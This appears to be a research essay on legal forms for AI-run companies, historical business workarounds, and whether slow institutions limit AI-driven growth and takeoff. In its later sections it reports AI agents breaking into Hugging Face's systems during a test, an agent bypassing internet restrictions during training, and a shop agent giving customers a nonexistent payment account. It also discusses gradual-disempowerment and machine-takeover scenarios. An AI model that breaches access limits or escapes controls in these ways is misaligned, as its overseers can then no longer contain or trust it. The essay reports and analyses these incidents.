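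The government gave way on this point. According to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, the committee resumed work in August, and that month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* describes this as a complete reversal. But the responsible person could be either a human or a legal person, such as a company, and Bullrich spoke of requiring the managing body to include "at least one legal person" competent to control automated systems. If a company can fill that role, the rule may not achieve the human control she promised. The responsible company could have few assets, and its own managers might be hard to trace.

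The final wording of the companies bill is still open, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it. The government called Congress into extraordinary session for December 2026, but the bill is not among the 11 agenda items listed in El Día's *Sesiones extraordinarias en diciembre*, so it will probably have to wait until 2027.

| | Delaware's draft | Argentina's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One member, either a person or a company | The owners of any type of company in the bill |
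| Management | An AI agent | AI agents alone in the original; at least one responsible person or company after the announced change |
| Who pays for harm | The AIC, and its member only in exceptional cases | The company, from its own assets |
| Scope | A 30-month trial for companies a committee admits | Permanent national law |
| Status in early December 2026 | Awaiting the January 2027 session | In the Senate, but not on the December agenda |

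### States that have banned AI personhood

At least three US states have enacted laws against AI personhood. The table lists them separately from two of the bills introduced elsewhere.

| State | What the measure does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and features of the environment | Enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Excludes AI from the legal definition of a person | Enacted in 2023 |
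| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognize AI personhood | Enacted in 2024 |
| Ohio | Would deny AI personhood and bar it from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager | Bill introduced in 2025 |
| Missouri | Would declare AI non-sentient and deny it personhood | Bill introduced in 2025 |

Morrison Foerster lists a narrower Delaware law, in effect since April 2026, that bars AI agents from holding licences as nurses or doctors. The law does not address personhood.

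The enacted bans may do little to stop companies like the AIC. In both Delaware and Argentina, the company would be the legal person and the AI agent would only run it. A law that denies personhood to software does not clearly cover that arrangement. The Ohio bill would cover it, because it bars AI from management. But US states generally let companies from other states do business within their borders and leave internal management to the state of incorporation. A court might therefore have to decide whether Utah or Ohio must accept a company that Delaware allows an AI agent to manage.

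### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues want AI-run companies for a different reason. They want to make it easier to establish in law which AI did what. They imagine a household that asks an AI agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, which consult models from several other companies. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use that connection.

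In their terms, the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity links each of an AI agent's actions to the human behind it, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity picks out a lasting AI actor with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the actor that caused the harm and gives it a reason to behave differently.

Many legal scholars think thin identity is enough, because the law can hold humans responsible. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a legal system in which only Walmart could be liable if one of its employees murdered people. Walmart often can't foresee such a crime, while the employee can choose not to commit it. Similarly, the user of an AI agent can't check every decision, because checking would cost more than the agent saved.

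The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate. A contract, loan or payment would count as the A-corp's act only if it carried this certificate. The manager could pass on narrower permissions, such as the power to spend up to $1,000 on computing. Since the law would require identifiable human owners, anyone could trace a certified act back to them.

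Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself. An AI agent needs computing power and money whatever its goal is, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose these resources. Managers would therefore share control only with agents whose goals matched their own, and A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and shut down. The surviving A-corps would behave like single actors with coherent goals and take precautions to avoid paying damages.

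This is a theoretical prediction, and parts of it are doubtful. An agent that exists for an hour to do one task has little reason to care whether its A-corp is solvent next year. Competition might also favour A-corps that hide the harm they do over those that avoid it. The certificate works well for contracts, because the other side can insist on seeing it. But an agent doesn't need a certificate to break into a network, and the culprit is hardest to find in such cases. Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary adoption would be enough, and suggest that governments could enforce the system by controlling access to US markets and computing power.

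A-corp owners would also face stricter rules than members under Delaware's draft. They could be held responsible whenever they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Delaware's exceptions focus on fraud, wilful violations and too little capital, so a member who was merely careless might not be held responsible.

### Would growth need AI-run companies?

Supporters of the AIC argue that AI agents will do business with each other regardless of the law, and that this business will move offshore if no US state provides for it. They also want data on how such businesses behave before they write permanent rules. A company that holds its own assets could help growth by making an agent's promises credible, since a supplier has more reason to trust an agent's order if it is backed by money that a court can seize.

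But an ordinary company already provides this, because its human directors can let AI agents do nearly all the work while the company signs the contracts and owns the assets. This is why David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said the AIC "seems like a solution in search of a problem". Legal capacity for AI is therefore not a prerequisite for AI-driven growth. It could still speed up growth if agents made far more decisions than directors could responsibly supervise. But removing the directors removes people who might stop a harmful decision because they fear prison, value their reputation or think the decision is wrong.

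Milei's government and the historian Yuval Noah Harari take opposite views of that trade. Milei has courted AI companies by promising light regulation, and his government presents the automated company as a way to update the law for a digital economy. Harari pointed out at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that humans make the decisions for existing legal persons, such as companies and, in some countries, rivers and gods, whereas an AI system could make its own. Recognizing an AI system as a legal person would therefore give something that is not human control over property and lawsuits for the first time. Bullrich's amendment would meet part of this objection by putting someone other than the AI system in charge of each company.

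### How much capital makes a penalty work?

If nobody can go to prison, the main penalty left is money, and a company can lose only what it has. Suppose an AIC can take an illegal shortcut that earns its owner $200,000, which the AIC pays out at once. The shortcut causes $5 million of harm, and the victims have a 50% chance of winning in court. The shortcut is worthwhile if

*G* > *p* × min(*D*, *K*),

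where *G* is the gain, *p* is the chance of losing in court, *D* is the harm and *K* is the company's capital. With capital of $5 million or more, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, so the shortcut makes no sense. With capital of $100,000, the expected penalty is only $50,000, and the shortcut pays.

In this example, $400,000 of capital would be enough to remove the incentive. If the victims had only a 10% chance of winning, because they struggled to find out which agent was responsible, the company would need $2 million. Making agents easier to identify therefore reduces the capital needed for deterrence, but not the capital needed to compensate victims. Victims who won against the company with $400,000 would recover only 8% of their losses. Fasken asks whether lawmakers should require insurance or a parent-company guarantee to cover this gap.

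The formula also assumes that whoever controls the company cares about losing its capital. Human owners usually do, but an AI agent might not. Dissolving the agent's company would not necessarily stop the agent either, because another owner could run a copy of it in a new company.

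## Can AI-driven growth bypass human institutions?

Growth may not have to wait for Delaware or Argentina to authorize AI-run companies, because businesses have often managed without the legal form that suited them best. Britain began to industrialize under the Bubble Act, which from 1720 to 1825 barred businesses from acting as corporations or issuing transferable shares without a charter from the Crown or Parliament. According to *Evolution of British business forms* (Fallis, 2017), the South Sea Company used its political influence to get the Act introduced because it wanted fewer rivals for investors' money.

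Anyone could still form a partnership, and early factory owners typically did. But each partner was liable for all of the firm's debts, down to his "last shilling and last acre", as the judge Lord Eldon put it. A partner could not freely sell his share, the firm dissolved when a partner died, and it could not sue in its own name. These rules were manageable for three relatives with a cotton mill but a serious obstacle for an insurance company with hundreds of investors.

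### How trusts replaced charters

Larger businesses got around the ban by using trusts. Trustees legally own property but must manage it for the benefit of other people. John Morley's *The Common Law Corporation* describes a company that did this about twenty years before the Act. Thomas Houghton leased a water supply from the City of London and assigned the lease to four trustees, who divided the future profits into 900 shares at £10 each. The city's pipe turned out to carry six tons of water an hour instead of nineteen. The trustees stopped paying rent, and the city sued. The courts held the trustees personally liable, but not the shareholders.

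At first the Act did deter some people. According to *‘Mr Morice is said to appear at the head’*, a slave trader named Morice asked five leading London lawyers how he could still raise money from the public. They suggested several structures, but he soon dropped the project.

But the authorities almost never enforced the Act before 1808, and lawyers gradually learned to work around it. Morley cites a study that identified about 1,400 joint-stock companies (companies with many shareholders) formed in Britain and Ireland between 1720 and 1844. Of the 514 companies sampled, 224 were unincorporated, and 209 of those had trustees hold their property.

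In 1844 Parliament let companies incorporate simply by registering. A census the next year found 966 companies in England with more than 25 shareholders. Only 84 were clearly corporations, and Morley assumes that nearly all the others were trusts. Because just four of those 882 incorporated, he infers that incorporation was not worth much. That inference is too strong, because the 1844 law did not offer limited liability, and companies that incorporated had to appoint an auditor and disclose their shareholders. The census also leaves out projects like Morice's that never started.

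Trusts had drawbacks. From about the 1820s, courts treated shareholders in these companies as partners, so an investor who had put in £100 could lose his house if the company failed. Lawsuits were also difficult. According to the *Hull Flax and Cotton Mill Company Act 1841*, the mill had run into difficulties because the law required every member to be named in legal proceedings. The company needed its own act of Parliament to sue through one person. In 1826 a similar rule protected a company from a shareholder who wanted to dissolve it, because he would have had to serve papers on all 300 other shareholders.

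These costs probably did not hold back the whole economy much. Paul (2023), in *Introduction*, is persuaded by Ron Harris's argument that the Bubble Act had little effect on the English economy. But legal forms did affect how firms organized themselves. Guinnane, Harris and colleagues (2007), in *Putting the Corporation in its Place*, compared Britain, the United States, France and Germany. They found that firms relied on partnerships for longer where the law was slow to offer a private limited company, a form better suited to small businesses.

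Parliament introduced general limited liability in 1855 for companies with at least 25 members, and lowered the minimum to seven a year later. Chaplin (2016) notes in *The origins of the 1855/6 introduction of general limited liability in England* that its adoption has puzzled historians. Fallis mentions a fear that British firms would incorporate in France or the United States, where limited liability was already available.

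Even the companies that avoided incorporation by using trusts depended on the state, because the trusts worked only if a court enforced them. The Court of Chancery had enforced trusts since the 1390s. It could question a dishonest trustee under oath and make him return the property itself, and it kept trustees' personal creditors from seizing trust property.

### Outside the guild towns

Manufacturers also avoided the craft guilds, which controlled who could practise a trade in a town. Fallis describes rural craftsmen who developed new techniques beyond the guilds' reach and sold their goods in guild towns on certain market days. A law of 1563 required seven-year apprenticeships across England, but judges applied it only to trades that had existed when it passed. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that this interpretation exempted many of the manufactures of Manchester, Birmingham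 and Wolverhampton.

This freedom also exposed merchants to theft. Those who sent wool to spinners in scattered cottages could not watch them work, and some spinners kept part of the wool. The worsted industry of Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire could do without guilds but still needed someone to police theft, so in 1777 Parliament authorized inspectors to do it.

### AI agents inside ordinary firms

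The closest AI counterpart to these workarounds is an ordinary company whose human directors leave most of the work to AI agents. This arrangement requires no new law.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest such firms could also grow larger than today's. A growing firm eventually becomes too hard to coordinate because people can share only so much information and employees may shirk. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to train them not to shirk. In one model they cite, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones operating across many industries.

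Competition could also push people out of final decisions. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which workers check a decision in turn, and each may correct an error or introduce a new one. The worker with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should go last. Suppose an AI system corrects 80% of errors and spoils 5% of sound decisions, while a manager corrects 60% and spoils 2%. The ratios are 16 and 30, so the manager should go last. If the AI system spoiled only 1% of sound decisions, its ratio would be 80, and the firm would make fewer mistakes by having it go last.

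Trials in 2025 suggested that AI was still some way from bypassing human institutions. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose stock, set prices and wrote to suppliers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave away discounts and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

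In a second phase, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. But they were ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

A similar shop at the *Wall Street Journal* lost hundreds of dollars in late 2025 after reporters persuaded the AI agent to give away its stock, including a PlayStation. When an AI "chief executive" tried to stop the giveaways, a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending its powers, and the agents accepted them. Models have improved since then, and reporters trying to trick an AI are harder to deal with than most customers. Still, the agents had no reliable way to check who held authority in the company, whereas ordinary firms can consult official registers and people who forge documents risk prison.

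### Research inside laboratories

AI research may be easier to automate than running a shop. A laboratory can write code, run experiments and train models on computers it controls, without persuading customers or suppliers at each step. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

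Both companies measured their own progress, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. People still supervised the work Claude led and still set OpenAI's research priorities. Help Net Security reported in September that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

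A share of 26% would not speed up research much. If it were a share of working time and AI did that part instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But a share that rises from 1% to 26% in six months could soon be much larger.

Governments also know least about what happens inside AI laboratories. Regulators can test a car without entering the factory, but Hadfield and Koh argue that this approach fails for the largest AI models, because outsiders cannot afford to reproduce them and would need to know which data and training methods the company used. They think governments will need access to information that companies now keep secret, though companies could manipulate what they share, as banks have done in official stress tests. This secrecy depends on trade secret law, an institution that helps stop employees from taking a laboratory's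 methods to a rival.

### Agents that trade with one another

AI agents might need people less if they had their own ways to identify each other, pay and settle disputes. Medieval merchants built something similar when they traded across Europe under the Law Merchant, a body of commercial customs that special courts at fairs could enforce quickly. Hadfield and Koh add that merchants kept records of each other's behaviour and formed clubs that could exclude cheats.

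Excluding cheats works only if they cannot return under another name. Suppose an agent expects to earn $1,000 from future deals and could gain $200 by taking payment for an order it never delivers. It does better to deliver if cheating would lose it those deals. If it can buy a new identity with an equally good reputation for $50, cheating leaves it $150 better off. People cannot change identity so easily, partly because states register them. Hadfield and Koh trace registration back to the fourth century BC, when Qin rulers in China imposed surnames so that they could tax people. AI agents have no comparable registry.

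A registry would also need rules for how long to keep records. Permanent records deter cheating, but they could shut an agent out of the market over a single accident. Agents might also erase or falsify their records. In one model that Hadfield and Koh cite, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can do this.

Unlike medieval merchants, software agents may be able to read each other's code. Suppose two agents would each gain by cheating, whatever the other did, but both would do better if both were honest than if both cheated. Each could run a program that is honest if the other's program is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. Neither would then gain by changing its program, because the other would cheat in response. This could replace a court in some deals, provided each agent could confirm that the code it read was the code the other was running. It would be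 harder with today's AI models, because their developers cannot reliably predict the models' behavior from their internal workings.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu 2026) proposes a complete system built on a blockchain. An agent would create its own identity and wallet from a pair of cryptographic keys, without approval from a bank or government. To hire another agent for a calculation, it would lock the payment in a smart contract, a program that releases the money when the other agent submits a proof that it did the work. Agents could pay each other a tenth of a cent, which is impractical on a card network that charges at least 30 cents a payment. They would spend their earnings on computing power and electricity.

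This is only a design, and Xu acknowledges large gaps in it. A smart contract can check a calculation, but it has to rely on a report of whether a drone delivered a parcel, and that report may be false. Blockchains take seconds or minutes to reach agreement, while agents may act in milliseconds. If a drone injures a bystander, no contract between agents covers the harm. Xu would make a human sponsor liable at first and move gradually towards insurance and deposits, so the system would initially depend on people, even though it aims to remove that dependence.

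Agents could also cooperate at the public's expense. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above competitive levels, and evidence of a similar effect after German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. The agents would have no reason to punish this through their own dispute system, so customers would still need a competition authority.

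### Moving to a permissive country

A government could attract automated industry by offering land, electricity and few rules. But an industry is harder to move than a company's registration, because it needs equipment that few countries make. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips.

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 had land, money and its government's support, but it still needed American export licences. In November the US authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips.

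The host country would also need foreign buyers, and other governments could block its exports. Many American states once restricted companies incorporated elsewhere, and Morley notes that the Supreme Court mostly allowed this until the 1910s. An economy whose machines mainly built more machines would need fewer foreign buyers. But its investors would still risk losing their money, as lenders to the Stuart kings did, because a ruler with the power to exempt a factory from any rule could also seize it.

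The table shows what each route would still need from people.

| Route | Chips, power and land | Courts and law | Customers | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents inside ordinary firms | Computing power, mostly rented | Company and contract law | The firm's existing buyers | Owners and staff who accept AI decisions |
| Research inside laboratories | Very large data centres, with grid connections and permits | Trade secrets and investors' contracts | Few at first, though investors expect sales later | Governments that allow the work to continue in private |
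| Trade between agents | Computing power from suppliers that people own | Remedies for physical harm and theft | People or firms that put in the first money | Banks or exchanges that convert the agents' money |
| A permissive country | Local land and power, but imported chips | A host government that keeps its promises | Mostly foreign buyers | Other countries that permit the trade |

AI-driven growth could come to depend less on people in some ways. Robots might build power plants, and AI agents might become each other's main customers. But people could still block that growth as long as they controlled the land, the courts and the police.

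### When institutions need people less

That veto might weaken as AI took over more work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems filled these roles more cheaply, institutions could neglect people with little harm to themselves. People could gradually lose influence even if no AI system rebelled. A firm or country that kept relying on people could fall behind its competitors.

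Kulveit and colleagues also expect these losses to reinforce each other. For example, companies could use their profits from automation to lobby for laws that favour more of it. Workers would then have less money and political influence to resist the next such law.

British history gives the argument some support. William III accepted limits on his power partly because he needed Parliament to vote taxes for his war. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies and relied on autonomous weapons would have less reason to bargain with its citizens. Many governments that depend on oil revenue are authoritarian, which fits this pattern. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a source of revenue that needs few workers.

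Retired people are another counterexample, since they do little paid work but many democracies still pay them generous pensions. They vote, and many own property. However, they live in countries that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire and want the pensions to continue. Nobody knows whether voters could protect themselves equally well if hardly anyone's work were needed.

Markets might not protect people either. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than they should, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from the others. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, machines go on making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. A reliable way to identify the mutants would remove the condition that produces this result.

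## Does slow institutional change limit the speed of an AI takeoff?

AI-driven growth still depends on courts, licensing boards, firms and voters, and many of these change slowly. If institutions are slow variables, meaning factors that change so gradually that they hold back faster processes that depend on them, much better AI might raise growth only a little until they catch up. Forecasters who agree about how fast AI models are improving can therefore disagree about how fast output will grow. Some expect growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and others expect it to stay close to 2% for decades.

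### Why growth might wait for institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy about as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades. In a 2025 guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, they stress that AI has its effects when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. Researchers first find a method, and companies turn it into products. Users then have to learn what the products are good for, and organizations and laws have to adapt. AI as Normal Technology describes diffusion as "limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025).

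A better model does little to speed up the last step. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that even AI systems that improved themselves would meet the same obstacles outside the laboratory. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does become able to improve itself.

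According to Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen similarly thinks that although AI is becoming far more powerful, people and organizations adopt new things slowly, and the resulting bottlenecks will prevent a growth explosion. One response is that slow firms do not have to change if new ones replace them, as happened in French cotton spinning, but start-ups cannot replace courts or licensing boards.

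Samuel Hammond, another economist, expects a dramatic but temporary speed-up. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he doubts that institutions as now designed would survive even a fraction of the pace that forecasters of explosive growth imagine. China's rapid growth started from a low base, whereas Hammond compares much faster growth in a rich economy to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds. He says anyone who expects growth to break through regulation is implicitly forecasting new institutions and massive violations of property rights.

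That last argument describes a drawback of explosive growth but does not show that such growth is impossible. Britain and Japan accepted this drawback to some degree when they overrode villagers' grazing rights and samurai stipends. Growth of 30% a year would probably also threaten large companies and landowners, who have more means to resist.

### Why it might not

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff think AI research can speed up long before most institutions react. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the mechanism with two quantities. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Better AI raises both, and the extra research produces still better AI. This loop needs chips and electricity, but it does not require institutions such as hospitals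 and schools to change first.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, follows this loop until a laboratory has AI far beyond human ability. The United States and China then set up special economic zones where robot factories can expand without the usual red tape. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects to the slow view's use of history. It accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

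The answer depends largely on whether a laboratory can build such AI without help from the outside world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* treats this as the central question in the dispute. Narayanan, in *AI Normal Technology*, argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If he is right, slow adoption would slow down AI development. In 2026 laboratories made rapid progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the results. This progress supports the fast view in those fields, but it is weaker evidence about work that AI can learn only in a hospital or on a building site.

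Kokotajlo's record partly supports each side. In 2021 he wrote an essay predicting events up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has conceded.

### From explosive growth to weak links

In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could restore the feedback between population and ideas that had sped up growth for most of history. That feedback broke down when people stopped having more children as they got richer, but an economy could use its output to build more AI workers.

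Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, extended this argument and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In their model, growth accelerates if a 1% increase in machines and AI workers directly raises output by more than about 0.68%, because 1% more research eventually adds about 0.32% through new ideas, bringing the total above 1%. Hammond expects the contribution from research to fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows.

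Recent models give more weight to bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that plenty of one task cannot make up for too little of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest tasks become weak links that hold back total output. Suppose AI could do, in unlimited amounts, all the tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP. If nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

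[1/(1 − *s*)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited software would make the country only 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. At that value, automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by about 19%. At σ = 0.75 the same automation would more than triple GDP, so the result depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas bring more automation. If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, or 13% in newer simulations that Jones presented in May (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). In this faster case, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. If some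 do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

If past patterns continue, the simulated growth paths with and without permanent weak links look the same for the next 75 years, so we can't use the simulations to determine which future to expect. The historical data are also shaky, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones considers. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and several co-authors find in newer work from 2026 that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

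Institutions can create weak links, which in these models are tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that organizational and political change could itself be a weak link. If the law required a doctor to approve every prescription, that task would need people however good AI became. An economy with many such rules would resemble the simulations with permanent weak links, except that lawmakers could change the rules.

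Institutions also affect how easily people can move to the work that remains. Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for 90% of GDP, and σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a tenfold rise in GDP, while a similar formula from Erdil and Besiroglu gives a hundredfold rise. The second figure is ten times higher because Erdil and Besiroglu let all the freed workers and resources move into the remaining 10% of tasks. In practice, a displaced clerk who wanted to become an electrician would need training, a licence and perhaps a home in another city. The speed of these moves also affects the growth rate. A hundredfold rise in GDP means growth of 36% a year if it takes 15 years, but less than 10% a year if it takes 50.

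### Two illustrations of delay

Two examples with invented numbers show how slow institutions could affect growth. In the first, a project takes 100 days. People spend 20 of those days negotiating, inspecting and signing, which AI cannot speed up. AI does the other 80 days' work 100 times faster, in 0.8 days. The project now takes 20.8 days, so it runs about 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only 5 times faster. To make the project ten times faster, people would have to cut their 20 days to about nine.

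This limits how quickly each project finishes, but not necessarily how many finish each year. If there are enough inspectors, a company can run a thousand projects at once, and each will still take 20.8 days.

The second illustration is about how technology spreads. Let *F* be the best available technology, which grows at rate *g*, and let *U* be the technology that firms actually use. Each year firms close a fixed share λ of the gap:

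d*U*/d*t* = λ(*F* − *U*).

In the long run *U* grows at the same rate as *F*, so λ(*F* − *U*) equals *gU*, and *U*/*F* settles at λ/(λ + *g*).

| Growth of the best technology (*g*) | Share in use if λ = 10% | Share in use if λ = 30% | Long-run growth of technology in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | 94% | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% | 50% | 30% |

Slow adjustment leaves firms far behind the best technology. It does not permanently lower their growth, because a wider gap gives them more to adopt each year, but it does delay the acceleration. If *g* jumped from 2% to 30% and λ were 10%, the technology in use would be growing by about 6% a year after one year, 20% after five years and 28% after ten.

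If there were instead a fixed limit on how fast firms could absorb improvements, say 5% a year however far they fell behind what was available, growth would stay at 5%. After ten years, they would be using roughly a tenth of what was available.

### Which limit fits real institutions?

Some institutions change more when people have more to gain from it, as the second illustration assumes. The British Parliament created more turnpike trusts and canal companies when trade grew and interest rates fell. Other institutions impose a fixed wait, such as a drug trial that must follow patients for five years. A fixed wait also lowers the level of technology in use without capping its growth. Suppose every innovation took ten years to reach users. If the best technology improved by 2% a year, users would have technology 82% as good as the best. If it improved by 30% a year, theirs would be 7% as good,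 but it would still improve by 30% a year.

An institution sets a true speed limit when it can make only so many decisions a year and cannot expand. A court has a limited number of judges, for example, and a grid operator can study only so many connection requests. This caps growth only if a bigger economy needs proportionally more decisions. Often it doesn't, because one general law can replace thousands of individual permissions, as Britain's 1844 law on company registration did. AI could also help officials decide faster.

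Most institutions therefore seem more like slowly adjusting constraints than fixed ceilings. But the adjustment rate λ can change. It can jump in wartime, and it can fall close to zero when powerful people expect to lose from a change, as when German landowners kept entail for more than a century after Napoleon's code.

The second illustration also assumes that the best technology keeps improving whether or not anyone adopts it. If Narayanan is right that AI must learn from use, or if laboratories need customers' money to buy chips, slow adoption would lower *g* as well. Institutions could then reduce the growth rate even without a fixed ceiling.

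### What firms have done with AI so far

According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, measured by the same Census question both times. If the remaining firms kept adopting AI at this rate, about 7% of them would start using it each year, so λ would be about 7%. This estimate is crude because it counts a firm that occasionally writes an advertisement with AI the same as one that has reorganized its whole business around it.

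Hours of use are more informative. Narayanan's slides report that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They also cite a survey study by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which estimates that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures predate the agents of 2026, which can work for hours without a person. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

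The gap between activity and output is clearest in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. The first illustration gives similar numbers if AI speeds up only about 36% of the work behind a release. The other 64% might include testing, design and deciding what customers want.

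Unclear responsibility is one institutional reason for slow AI adoption. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025) argues that new technologies stall when organizations push uncertainty and liability onto individual users. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, cite a European Commission survey in which firms named legal barriers such as liability among the top obstacles to adopting AI. But such surveys cannot show how much faster firms would adopt AI if the law were clear, since many firms also doubt AI's reliability or lack staff who can use it.

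### Deliberate slowdowns in 2026

AI companies also slowed down on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

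On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. The company then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which those models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

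A single two-week pause delays later progress by two weeks but does not reduce its speed. Repeated pauses would, because a company that stopped for two weeks in every eight would lose a quarter of its training time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more systematic approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026): outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

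An agreed pace of AI development could limit the speed of a takeoff, but only if companies and governments enforced it. The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

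### Does competition speed up change?

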